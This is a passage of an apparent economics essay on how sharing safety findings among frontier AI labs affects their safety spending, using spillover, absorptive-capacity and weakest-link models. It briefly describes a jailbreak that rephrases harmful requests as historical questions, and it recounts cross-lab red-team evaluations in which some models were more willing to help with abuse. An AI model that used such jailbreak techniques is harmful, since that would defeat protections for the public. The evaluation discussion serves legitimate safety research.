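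A joint budget for safety is therefore risky unless the labs share most of what it pays for. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggest that members of a research agreement will share more than firms outside one, and that the sharing rate could reach 1 if they integrated their laboratories. They also expect generic early research to spread more easily than applied development. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange seems far from an integrated laboratory, since it appears to consist mostly of warnings. If its members agreed on their total safety budgets but shared no more than they do now, they would probably agree on less, going by the model. Members of a jointly run institute that gave all its results to every lab would be much closer to the bottom row of the table.

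Labs may also disagree about whether they want such an institute. Atallah (2005), in *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers*, found that a firm prefers to keep its research separate when little of its own research spills over to its rival and much of its rival's spills over to it. A lab that publishes little but reads a lot of other labs' research would give up that advantage by joining.

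d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also consider firms that coordinate everything, including output. With full sharing, each would do 5 of safety work instead of 4, but together they would sell 10 units instead of 12 and customers would pay more. The benefit of joint budgeting assumes that the labs resist this temptation, and Sovinsky (2021), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, examines whether rivals use research ventures to collude on products. Whether competition law would let labs set safety budgets together is a separate question from whether it would help.

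Even the best of these arrangements produces less research than would be best for customers and firms combined. At a sharing rate of one half, the best amount for them in this example is 8.57, nearly four times what the labs do under either budget. This calculation also omits outsiders, who would presumably want even more research.

### Whether two labs' work really adds up

The result for full sharing depends on the questionable assumption that labs can add their cost reductions together. At γ = 2, a lab would have to spend 16 to lower its unit cost by 4. Two labs that share everything could each lower costs by 2, add the results, and spend only 8 in total. Splitting the work halves the spending only because each lab stops before research gets expensive. *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (2000) questions the model's validity for large spillovers on this ground.

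The assumption is reasonable if the labs explore different things. One lab might look for jailbreaks in text and the other in images, so neither would use up the other's easy discoveries. If both would find the same easy problems first, the model should add their spending together before applying diminishing returns, rather than after. The main alternative model, from Kamien, Muller and Zang's *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (1992), does this.

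They found that firms that share their results but set budgets separately improve their technology less and charge higher prices than firms that do their research independently. Of the arrangements they compared, customers did best under a venture that shares results and sets budgets jointly.

Let M = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2 again, but with the labs' spending added before the safety results are calculated. With separate budgets, the safety level falls from 2.86 without sharing to 2.00 at a sharing rate of one half and 1.25 with full sharing. At a sharing rate of one half, the level was 3.33 when the results were added instead. Each lab's budget falls from 8.2 to 2.7 and then to 0.8. Full sharing with joint budgets restores the safety level to 2.86, and each lab spends 4.1, half of what it spent without sharing.

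In both models, sharing lowers spending when labs set their budgets separately. The models differ on whether moderate sharing makes labs safer, and on whether setting budgets jointly can raise spending above its original level or only maintain the same protection at half the cost. The answer for AI safety probably depends on the kind of work. Two labs that test the same kind of model for the same dangers are likely to duplicate much of each other's work, while labs with different research programmes have more to learn from each other.

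### When customers reward security

In both models, a lab's rival benefits from shared findings by becoming cheaper, and this is bad for the lab. Gal-Or and Ghose start from the opposite possibility, that shared findings make customers trust the whole industry more. Two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Demand for the first firm's product is

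q₁ = a − b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + B₁

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices. A higher b₁ means that the firm loses more customers when it raises its own price, and a higher b₂ means that it gains more when its rival does. The last term is how far security shifts demand:

B₁ = x₁ − αx₂ + dθ₂x₂ − g₁

The firm gains customers by investing x₁ in its own security. It loses some when its rival invests x₂, because the rival looks safer by comparison, and α is the size of that loss. But if the rival shares what it has learned, customers also trust the firm more, since they know it can use that knowledge. This added trust is dθ₂x₂, where θ₂ is the share of its work that the rival passes on.

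The leakage cost, g₁, is the business a firm loses if its disclosures leak. It rises as the firm shares more and falls as its rival shares more, since customers may then hear about the rival's flaws too. Firms have some reason to fear leaks. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting internet security problems, of passing its vulnerability information to third parties, and later cut ties with the centre.

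More security lets a firm charge more, and the gain is larger when its price is already high. The rival's investment and sharing can raise that price, partly by increasing customers' trust and partly by making the rival's product more attractive, which leads the rival to raise its own price and lets the firm do the same. Each firm then gains more from spending another dollar on security, so investment and sharing are strategic complements. A firm will share for selfish reasons, because helping its rival discourages the rival from cutting prices, and customers pay for some of the firms' gains through higher prices.

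An example with invented numbers and a fixed sharing rate shows how large the effect could be. Let a = 10, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0.5, α = 0.2 and d = 0.5, with a cost of x² for investing x. Each firm invests 4.63 without sharing. At a sharing rate of one half, it invests 5.79, or 25 percent more, if nothing leaks. A leakage cost of about 2, a fifth of a, would cancel the increase. If customers gave no credit for shared knowledge (d = 0) and the leakage cost were only 1, investment would fall to 4.17.

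Gal-Or and Ghose also find that firms share and invest more when their products are closer substitutes, because they then have more to gain from softening price competition. In the example, raising b₂ from 0.5 to 0.8 makes sharing increase investment by 50 percent instead of 25. But it also raises the price firms charge without sharing from 9.1 to 13.1, whereas tighter competition would normally lower it. The price rises because a higher b₂ with the same b₁ makes the market as a whole less sensitive to price. If b₁ also rises to 1.3, which keeps the market's overall sensitivity the same, sharing increases investment by only 24 percent. The claim about tighter competition therefore deserves less weight than the finding that sharing and investment are complements.

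In this model, firms that set their budgets jointly share and invest more than firms that set them separately, though still less than would be best for society. Joint budgeting has this effect because each firm's investment helps its rival on balance, as it does in the d'Aspremont and Jacquemin model when the sharing rate is above one half.

The complementarity holds only if, among other conditions, customers don't leave a firm too quickly when its rival invests. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore assume that α is no larger than dθ + b₂/2b₁, where θ is the lower of the two firms' sharing rates if they differ. Sharing must also make customers trust the other firm more. If sharing reduced that trust, perhaps because news of one firm's flaws made everyone nervous, d would be negative and neither firm would share anything.

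The effect also depends on what kind of cost the shared findings reduce. If they lower a one-off cost, such as designing a training set, the complementarity still holds. If they lower a cost that grows with sales, the rival can cut its prices and the result moves back towards free-riding. For example, a lab that uses a filter to check every answer pays to run it on each query, so sharing a cheaper filter lowers its rival's cost of supplying its product.

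Customers who are satisfied with a product's safety could also undo the effect. In the equation, an extra unit of security attracts the same number of customers however secure the product already is. Gal-Or and Ghose state that their results also hold if each extra unit attracts fewer customers than the last, but this can't be true if the number falls sharply enough. Suppose customers want a certain standard of safety and don't care about anything beyond it. A lab that gets halfway to the standard with its rival's findings has only the other half to pay for, so it spends less.

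Finally, Gal-Or and Ghose note that one can read investment in their model as the level of security a firm achieves, which sharing makes cheaper to reach. That level can rise while a lab's own safety spending falls. For example, if sharing cut the cost of reaching any level by 40 percent, a lab might aim for a level that would once have cost 25 percent more and still spend a quarter less than before. Higher investment in their sense is therefore good evidence of more protection but weaker evidence of a bigger budget.

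### Whether AI customers can see safety and pay for it

Many of a frontier lab's customers are businesses that build products on its models, and they have an interest in some kinds of safety. Tsoy gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot might offer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. This would damage the agency's reputation but not directly the model provider's. The provider can still charge more for a model that causes fewer such accidents.

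How much more safety data the provider collects depends on bargaining, and it gets only part of the gain. Suppose it charges a subscription and keeps half the gain, and the benefit of the data grows with the square root of the amount. While its customers still do some safety training of their own, the provider will collect roughly a quarter of the amount that would maximise its and its customers' combined profits. With a square root, the returns to extra data diminish slowly, so halving the provider's reward cuts the amount it collects to a quarter.

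As long as customers do their own safety training, they cut back as the provider does more, and the final product is no safer than before. The fee they pay the provider is then for the effort they save. The provider's extra work reduces accidents only once it has done so much that customers stop training altogether.

Competition among the customers has the opposite effect. Each business's own training benefits only itself, so it can win sales from competitors by having fewer accidents. Tsoy finds that businesses generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The same kind of rivalry made separate labs do more than twice as much safety work as joint ones when they shared nothing.

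A pool of shared safety work could weaken a provider's incentive to invest in safety, because its investment would also improve its rivals' offers. A customer could threaten to switch to a rival model with many of the same safeguards, and with full sharing the provider couldn't charge anything extra for its own safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* supports this with the general point that spillovers dampen firms' incentive to compete for customers by making safer products. Tsoy concludes that competition between providers lowers their fees without changing their safety investment, but that conclusion assumes that a competing offer limits the fee by a fixed amount, which wouldn't hold if providers shared their safety work.

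All this assumes that customers know how safe a model is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews literature suggesting that the less customers can see of a product's safety, the further firms fall short of the right level of care. A firm's reputation can partly make up for this, though less well in more competitive markets. A travel agency can learn something about a model's everyday errors by counting the complaints it receives, but it is poorly placed to find out whether the model would help someone attack a power grid.

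The agency also might not pay to prevent that, since the victims would mostly be other people and its bookings would be the same with or without the safeguard. So the case for complementarity looks strongest for ordinary reliability, where customers both notice the safety work and benefit from it. Customers seem unlikely to supply much of the incentive for safety work on weapons and large cyberattacks, unless they treat a lab's general reputation as a sign of product quality.

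### Paying for safety research jointly

If labs do too little research that helps everyone, they could pay somebody else to do it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a specialised insurer that would cover a few leading AI developers against catastrophic losses, ideally as a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company in the AI insurance business. Governments would have to make the insurance compulsory, because a lab would go bankrupt before paying damages larger than everything it owns, and so has little reason to insure against them.

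Suppose a dollar of research would save each of five labs 40 cents in expected claims. None of them would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $2. American car insurers similarly fund a joint institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. This was easier because three large insurers made up about 80 percent of the market. Trout acknowledges that such cooperation between insurers is the exception.

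Unlike labs that set a joint budget, an insurer also has no reason to limit competition on safety when little is shared, because it wants fewer claims and doesn't care which policyholder wins the most customers. This argument is weaker for a mutual insurer, because its owners are the competing labs, which do care. Insurance also makes accidents less costly to the lab that causes them, which could lower that lab's own safety spending. To prevent that, the insurer has to inspect the labs and charge careful ones less, but it would have little to base the discount on for a danger that has never produced a claim.

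Kapelko's *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a levy instead. A broker would match labs that want to cooperate on computing power, data or model design, and charge a fee that pays for alignment research. A Pigouvian tax is set equal to the harm an activity does to others. Here the harm is that cooperation makes powerful models arrive sooner, which leaves less time to make them safe.

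The fee per deal is

r = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ

where λ is how fast safety research progresses, τ is how long it continues before release, D is the damage from an unsafe release, k is the factor by which the deal multiplies the labs' combined value, and μ is how fast that value grows anyway. Say λ is 0.1 a year, τ is two years, D is $100 billion, the deal adds 2 percent and value grows by 30 percent a year. The two labs then gain a combined seven weeks or so, the chance of an unsafe release rises by about 1.1 percentage points, and the fee is $1.1 billion.

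Labs would pay the broker only if the deal was worth more than the fee and arranging it themselves would cost more than the fee. Kapelko thinks direct deals are that expensive, since labs must find compatible assets, agree on intellectual property and check that each side keeps its word. A fee of $1.1 billion would give labs that met through the broker a considerable incentive to deal directly the next time, so the broker would have to exclude any it caught doing so.

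The levy uses cooperation on capabilities to fund safety research. The fee depends on how much a deal speeds up AI development, so an exchange of jailbreaks would raise almost nothing. The levy also fails if too much of the research it funds makes models more capable. Kapelko derives the share beyond which brokering more deals doesn't help, because each one speeds up the danger more than the protection.

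Neither proposal determines what labs would do with their own budgets, and a joint fund could easily reduce them. Suppose two labs each want $100 million worth of protection, do interchangeable research and share half of it, so that each spends $66.7 million. If each also pays $10 million into a fund whose results both can use in full, each gets $20 million worth of protection from the fund and cuts its own research to $53.3 million. Including its contribution, each lab then spends $63.3 million, less than before, for the same level of protection.

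The fund would do better to pay for work that the labs wouldn't otherwise do, since they would have no spending of their own on it to cut. If early results made that work productive enough, a lab might even start spending on it.

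## What a lab must spend to use other labs' findings

Most of the models so far treat a rival's findings as free to use. In practice, a lab needs people who can understand a finding, try it on the lab's own AI models and adapt it, and its own safety researchers are usually best placed to do this. A lab that cut its safety team because its rivals shared more might lose the ability to use what they shared. The need to keep this ability, called absorptive capacity, gives a lab a reason to keep spending on safety, but usually not a strong enough one to cancel out free-riding.

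### Research as a way of learning

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, introduced the idea into the economics of research. Economists had usually assumed that research produces one thing, new information. Cohen and Levinthal argued that it also helps a firm learn from its competitors, universities and government laboratories. With x for the firm's own research, their equation for what a firm adds to its stock of knowledge is

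z = x + γ(θX + T)

where X is the research of all the other firms in the industry, θ is the sharing rate and T is knowledge from outside the industry. The new term is γ, the firm's absorptive capacity, which is the fraction of the available outside knowledge that it manages to use. It lies between 0 and 1. It rises with the firm's own research, but by less with each extra dollar, and it is lower when the outside knowledge is harder to learn.

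Suppose the other firms do 100 units of research, half of it spills over, and T is zero. A firm that does 10 units of its own research can use 20 percent of what spills over, so it gains 20 units of knowledge, 10 from its own work and 10 from others'. If an 11th unit of research raises its absorptive capacity to 22 percent, its total rises to 22 units. The extra unit of research therefore adds two units of knowledge, one directly and one by letting the firm use more of the others' research. If all the others' research spilled over, the extra unit would add three.

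A larger spillover can therefore raise research spending, because the more there is to learn, the more a firm gains from being able to learn it. But rivals also learn more from the firm and may take its customers, and a firm that already knows a lot may gain less from knowing more. Cohen and Levinthal concluded that the learning motive is most likely to outweigh these effects when outside knowledge is hard to use. A firm's own research then adds more to its absorptive capacity, and its rivals get less from its findings. The motive is also relatively stronger when a rival's progress reduces the firm's profits only slightly.

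Aghion and Jaravel point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that the increase is relative to a world without spillovers, so firms may still do less research than would be best for society.

Dreyfus's *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing* adds the cost of finding out what other firms know. In that version, searching for outside knowledge and doing research make each other more worthwhile, because a firm that never searches has nothing to absorb. A pool such as the Frontier Model Forum's lowers the cost of searching, but members still have to pay to absorb what they receive.

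### Evidence from American manufacturers

Cohen and Levinthal tested their argument on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms, in 151 lines of business. The Federal Trade Commission had recorded each unit's research spending as a percentage of its sales between 1975 and 1977. A separate survey had asked research managers how relevant each of eleven scientific fields was to progress in their line of business, how much outside sources such as universities and suppliers contributed, and how well patents, secrecy and other methods protected new products and processes. Cohen and Levinthal treated strong protection as a sign of small spillovers.

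Cohen and Levinthal had no direct measure of how hard it was to learn from others, so they assumed that basic sciences such as physics produce knowledge less tailored to a firm's needs than applied sciences such as metallurgy do, and that a firm therefore has to do more research of its own to use it. The results fitted this assumption. When managers rated a basic science one point more relevant on a seven-point scale, research spending was higher by about 0.19 percent of sales. For an applied science, it was lower by about 0.08 percent of sales. Computer science was an exception because its estimate was close to those of some basic sciences, even though it is an applied field. They suggested that it advanced so quickly that firms needed more research to keep up, which is probably even truer of AI.

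Strong protection against spillovers was associated with higher research spending, more so in industries that relied on applied science than in those that relied on basic science. Within the broad chemicals and electrical equipment industries, however, firms spent more on research where protection was weaker. That result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance under one of the statistical methods, and Cohen and Levinthal did not regard it as a direct test of their model.

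These comparisons are between industries, so they can't show what happens when the same firms start sharing more. An industry where knowledge leaks easily may also have better opportunities for research, and the study could only roughly control for such differences. The more basic claim, that firms must do their own research to learn from others, has stronger support. *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) cites later studies that support it, including one of industries in thirteen countries and one of drug companies.

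Cohen and Levinthal found that protection had a more positive effect on research spending in concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the sales and each loses more when a rival improves. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the argument to frontier labs, because frontier AI is also concentrated and spillovers may discourage research there more than in less concentrated industries. However, a lab probably loses fewer customers when a rival improves its defences against misuse than when a rival improves its product.

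### Choosing how specialised to be

A lab can also influence how useful its research is to others. Leahy and Neary report a formula from a model that Kamien and Zang published in 2000, in which each firm chooses how specialised its research is. This choice, δ, runs from 0 for general research to 1 for research so specific to the firm that nothing passes in either direction. For two labs, the first lab's effective level is

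z₁ = x₁ + θ(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) × x₁^δ₁ × x₂^(1 − δ₁)

If both labs spend the same amount x and share everything, this becomes x(1 + (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)). Two labs with completely general research each get 2x, twice what they would have alone. If both choose a δ of one half, each gets only 1.25x. If either specialises completely, neither learns anything from the other.

A lab could therefore publish everything and still give its rivals very little, for instance by building all its safety tools around its own internal software. But in this model the lab would also learn less from its rivals, so specialising this way makes sense only if it fears their progress more than it values their findings.

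The formula works best for labs of similar size. If a lab with a δ of one half spends nine times as much as its rival and shares fully with it, and the rival's research is completely general, the formula implies that the lab can use one and a half times everything the rival knows. Leahy and Neary note this flaw and another in Cohen and Levinthal's version, where the fraction of outside knowledge a firm can use doesn't depend on how much there is.

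### How much absorption limits free-riding

A simpler formula, made up for illustration, shows what the cost of absorption could do to two equal labs' safety budgets:

z₁ = x₁ + θx₂ × x₁/(x₁ + k)

The parameter k measures how hard outside findings are to use. A lab that spends k on its own safety work can use half of what its rival shares. The probability of an accident is exp(−z), and an accident costs the lab 100. The labs share everything, so θ is 1. Each lab sets its own budget to minimise its expected loss plus its spending.

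| | Own spending | Share of rival's findings used | Probability of an accident | Expected loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 4.61 | – | 1.00% | 5.61 |
| Pool, k = 0 | 2.30 | 100% | 1.00% | 3.30 |
| Pool, k = 1 | 2.76 | 73% | 0.84% | 3.60 |
| Pool, k = 10 | 3.76 | 27% | 0.83% | 4.59 |

When findings take no effort to use, each lab halves its spending. At k = 1 it cuts spending by about 40 percent, and at k = 10 by about 18 percent. The need to absorb findings reduces free-riding here, but sharing still lowers each lab's spending.

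Labs cut their spending less at k = 10 than at k = 1 mainly because they can use less of each other's work. Their desire to learn from each other explains little of the difference. At k = 10, learning makes a lab's next dollar about 20 percent more productive, which adds 0.18 to the safety level it aims for. It gets 1.03 of that level from its rival's findings, so it cuts its own spending to 3.76 (4.61 + 0.18 − 1.03). At k = 1, learning also adds 0.18, but the lab gets 2.02 from its rival, so it cuts its spending further.

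Leahy and Neary prove a general version of this. When absorption takes effort, a firm's own research becomes more effective, but the effective sharing rate falls. In the example with k = 10, another dollar of the rival's spending is worth only 23 cents of the lab's own spending, even though the labs share everything. They also find that the boost to a firm's own research is largest at intermediate difficulty, because a firm doesn't need research to learn from findings that take no effort to use, and research doesn't help with findings that are impossible to use.

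The need to spend money on absorbing other labs' findings also weakens the case for joint budgeting. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, joint budgets raise research spending only when the sharing rate is above one half. Leahy and Neary show that this threshold applies to the effective rate, so labs that share everything and set their budgets together could still do less research than they would separately. Grünfeld, in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, also finds that absorptive capacity raises the sharing rate at which joint research ventures begin to increase research.

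Firms also need their own research to use knowledge from outside the industry. Leahy and Neary find that a larger supply of this outside knowledge reduces the effective sharing rate between rivals, so each firm has less reason to limit its own research for fear of helping the others. Safety research from universities and government institutes might therefore discourage labs' own spending less than the same research from a rival would, though it could still replace some of the work labs would have done themselves.

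### When the need to learn would raise spending

In the made-up formula, sharing can raise a lab's spending only if the lab would have spent less than 1 without it. Suppose a lab spends x and receives a small amount y of new findings. Learning raises the safety level it aims for by about yk/(x + k)², and the findings provide yx/(x + k) of safety. The lab spends more only if the first amount is larger, which requires k/(x + k) > x. Since k/(x + k) can't exceed 1, x must be below 1. This limit stays the same when the lab receives more findings.

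A lab that spends less than 1 accepts an accident probability above 37 percent, so this case covers dangers that labs do very little about. If an accident costs 1.5 instead of 100 and k is 1, two equal labs each spend 0.41 without a pool and 0.46 with one.

Sharing could also raise spending on a serious danger if a lab needed a team of some minimum size to use any outside findings. Suppose an accident again costs 100, and a lab learns nothing from its rival if it spends less than 5 but can use everything if it spends 5 or more. Two equal labs would then each spend 5, more than the 4.61 they would spend without a pool. The extra 0.39 gives each lab access to all of the other's work, which makes an accident very unlikely and reduces each lab's total expected cost from 5.61 to about 5.00.

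The need to learn increases spending only if the smallest useful team costs somewhat more than the lab already spends. If the minimum were 3, each lab would spend 3, which is less than before. If it were above about 5.6, neither lab would think the team worth paying for, and both would ignore the pool. Research into the internal workings of models could meet this condition, because a lab with one or two specialists may be unable to do much with another lab's methods, but nobody seems to have measured it.

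A lab can also be too far behind for sharing to have any effect. Aghion and Jaravel make this point about firms and countries with little absorptive capacity, for which more outside knowledge may not increase the incentive to catch up. Suppose an accident would cost a lab 0.8 and its rival spends 4. On its own, the lab would spend nothing. In the original formula, without the minimum team, it starts spending if k is below 16, because the first dollar then gives it enough access to the rival's work to be worthwhile. If k is above 16, it still spends nothing.

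Such a lab may not realise what it is missing, because recognising that a new finding is important takes some expertise. For the same reason, a lab that closes a research team to save money may find it hard to return to the field later. Neither effect appears in the models above, where labs choose a budget once and know exactly what their rivals' findings are worth.

### Jailbreak reports, tests and training methods

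A jailbreak report probably has a low k, because the recipient can enter the prompt into its own model and see whether it works. One simple jailbreak rephrases a harmful request as a question about how people did the same thing in the past. OpenAI (2025) tried it on several models and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more vulnerable to it than its own o3. A warning about this jailbreak would therefore have been more valuable to Anthropic than to a lab whose models already resisted it. Either lab could have cheaply tested whether its models were vulnerable, but repairing the weakness would have cost more.

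Test suites are harder to use, as the exchange that produced this result showed. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Both labs relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, and they published the results in late August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with abuse.

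When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, each lab ran its own tests, so neither had to learn to run the other's. They still had to adapt tests designed for their own models to the other company's, as a lab borrowing a test suite would. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's side of the work, reports that most of Anthropic's tests used a text-based setup that didn't follow the recommended way of using OpenAI's models, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests also required writing the beginning of the model's answer, which OpenAI did not let outside users do.

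OpenAI had similar problems when it tested Claude. The two companies use different structures for the instructions that developers give a model, so OpenAI dropped some tests to keep the comparison fair. It had also built one set of conversations by having people look for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. Replaying these conversations to Claude could show whether it shared those weaknesses, but not whether it had others.

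Interpreting the results required the most expertise. In one test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions, applied about 20 jailbreak variations to each, and scored the answers with an automated grader. The Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers checked many of the errors by hand and concluded that the grader caused most of the difference. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide prejudice against certain tenants. Claude Opus 4 replied with a list of lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader marked this as a failure because it wasn't an outright refusal. A lab that borrowed the test and looked only at the scores might have spent money trying to fix what was mostly a grading error.

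This supports the view that a lab needs its own safety researchers to use other labs' tests well. But OpenAI also found the evaluations fairly straightforward to run and expected shared tools and standards to make future rounds easier. For a lab that already has a large safety team, k may not be very high.

It is hard to tell from the exchange whether shared tests change what labs spend. OpenAI said that Anthropic's results generally matched its existing research priorities, and it had already released GPT-5, which improved in several of the same areas, before the reports came out. It found some of the less familiar scenarios useful, such as tests of whistleblowing. In any pool, the findings that labs can use most easily are probably those in areas they already research, which are also the most likely to duplicate their own.

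Training methods probably have the highest k. A lab that receives one has to adapt it to its own model and data, pay for the training runs and check that the method hasn't made the model worse in other ways. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5's improved resistance to misuse to a technique called Safe Completions. Another lab could learn the technique from a paper, but it would still need skilled staff and a lot of computing power to find out whether it worked on its own models.

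The formula implies that sharing would cut a lab's spending most where findings are easiest to use, such as in the search for new jailbreaks, and least for training methods. This assumes the findings replace the lab's own work and leaves out the repairs a jailbreak report can prompt.

### AI agents and the cost of absorption

Labs increasingly use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, for the kind of work needed to absorb a finding. In the 2025 exchange, Anthropic's agents ran 50 investigations of each model, each with about 100 turns of conversation. Anthropic has since released Petri, an open-source tool that it says uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. In 2026 Anthropic used Petri to simulate deployments in which a model's failure could plausibly cause harm. People then worked on the results by hand. Any lab can use Petri instead of building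 its own tool.

AI agents could weaken the link between doing research and being able to use other people's, on which Cohen and Levinthal's argument depends. Labs have had to do their own safety research to learn from others' because the knowledge needed to understand it was in their researchers' heads. If an agent can read another lab's method, adapt the code to its own lab's systems and run the first experiments, its lab may be able to use the finding without having worked in that field.

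In the example with two equal labs, a fall in k from 10 to 1 lowers each lab's spending from 3.76 to 2.76, while the probability of an accident barely changes. Making findings easier to use would thus bring back much of the free-riding that the difficulty had prevented, and the labs would take almost all the benefit as savings. The lab that did no safety work of its own would instead start spending as k fell. With a rival that spends 4, it would spend nothing at k = 20, 0.08 at k = 10 and 0.25 at k = 1. Agents might therefore reduce safety spending at the leading labs and increase it at labs that had been doing no safety work.

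How far k has fallen is uncertain, and it has probably fallen by different amounts for different findings. Agents seem well suited to trying a jailbreak on many models or getting a borrowed test to run. They save a lab less when the finding is a training method, because the lab still has to pay for the training runs. Judging results may also remain a bottleneck. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the 2025 tests, which could have biased the results, and OpenAI's grader made the errors described above. Models newer than those used in 2025 may make fewer such mistakes, but a lab still has to check whether they do.

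Agents also make a lab's own safety research more productive, which can lower its spending even without a pool. If safety budgets fell after labs began sharing, the cause could therefore be agents rather than the pool. To separate the two effects, labs could record how much staff time and computing power they need to get another lab's test or method working, and compare this with how much they would need to develop one themselves.

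## When one lab's accident harms all of them

So far, each lab has borne only its own losses, but a large AI accident might hurt other labs too. Governments could respond with rules for the whole industry, customers could lose trust in all labs' models, and a serious enough accident could physically harm people everywhere, including at other labs. Labs would then have a selfish reason to help their rivals with safety. But some might also leave the safety spending to whichever lab has the most to lose.

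*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares AI with nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the whole US industry, and plant owners realised they were "hostages of each other". When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging facts began to come out, other owners pressed the two sides to settle. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years.

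Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list large shared losses among five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. But not every failure is shared. A minor one may simply send customers to a rival, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The argument here is about accidents that people notice and blame on AI in general. (How a shared danger affects the speed of AI development, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) examine, is a separate question.)

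### The sum, the weakest and the best

Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a shared benefit add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes only the smallest or the largest contribution counts. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied this idea to computer systems and illustrated it with a city's defences. If a wall's strength depends on all the work its builders put in, the city's safety depends on their total effort. If the enemy can climb over the lowest stretch, safety depends on the builder who did the least, and if the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the one who did the most.

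In Varian's model, lab i gains vᵢ if the system holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so it maximises

P(F(x₁, x₂))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where P is the probability that the system holds and F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two labs' efforts.

Efforts add up when the labs' work is interchangeable, for example when they build a joint collection of dangerous prompts and train all their models to refuse them. The lab with the highest ratio of benefit to cost wants the largest collection, so it does all the work while the others free-ride. A lab with lower costs may do none of the work if it has much less to gain.

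Someone who wants help making a weapon can try every lab's model and needs only one of them to answer, so everyone's protection depends on the lab with the weakest safeguards. Free-riding doesn't work here, because a lab that falls below the others lowers its own protection too. But the lab with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone, and the others gain nothing by exceeding it.

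When one discovery is enough for every lab, the outcome depends on the most successful lab. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, suggest formal verification as an example, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended. If one lab found a way to do this for frontier models and shared it, a second, less effective method would add little. The first lab would pay for the discovery and all the others would free-ride.

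Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in experiments where people contributed one after another. As expected, participants free-rode least when the smallest contribution determined the group's outcome and most when the largest did.

Varian finds that if labs' costs differ, adding more labs makes the system safer when safety depends on their combined effort, because a newcomer may be especially good at the work. More labs make the system less safe when safety depends on the weakest one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a related point about labs that care only about the public good. If each of five such labs had an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 percent.

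### Why carelessness spreads

Someone looking for help with a weapon will seek out the weakest lab, but accidents can start at any lab, even a careful one. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies this kind of danger using airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from another airline, as happened with Pan Am flight 103 in 1988.

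In their example, an explosion costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20 percent chance of losing its plane to one of its own bags. If its rival doesn't screen, it also has a 10 percent chance of losing the plane to a bag transferred from the rival. When the rival screens, the airline's own screening prevents an expected loss of 200, so it is worth the cost. When the rival doesn't, the airline has a 10 percent chance of losing the plane anyway, so its own screening prevents an expected loss of only 180, which is less than it costs.

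Each airline therefore does whatever it expects the other to do. It is stable for both to screen or for neither to, although each pays 185 if both screen and expects to lose 280 if neither does. Because their choices are strategic complements, neither airline wants to free-ride, but each needs to be confident that the other will screen.

Sharing knowledge could raise spending in this situation. If the airlines pooled what they knew about screening and cut its cost from 185 to 175, each would screen regardless of what it expected the other to do. Airlines that had been spending nothing would spend 175 each.

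One bomb destroys one plane, whereas an AI accident that led to a ban would hit every lab. That is closer to another case that Kunreuther and Heal consider, a computer network in which one infected machine can damage all the rest. If p is the chance of a loss that starts at home, q the chance of one that spreads from each careless member, L the loss and n the number of members, protecting yourself when nobody else does is worth

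pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

With the airline numbers, this is 180 for two members, 131 for five and about 1 for fifty. There are few frontier labs, so careless rivals would probably reduce but not eliminate a lab's incentive to protect itself.

Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could require airlines to screen bags, and its members could refuse bags from airlines that didn't. Labs can't protect themselves in a similar way, because they can't opt out of the public's reaction to a rival's accident.

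### A large lab and a small lab

An invented example shows what sharing does when the least protected lab determines the risk to both. An accident would cost a large lab 100 and a small lab 20. Its probability is exp(−e), where e is the less protected lab's level of protection, and each unit of protection costs a lab 1.

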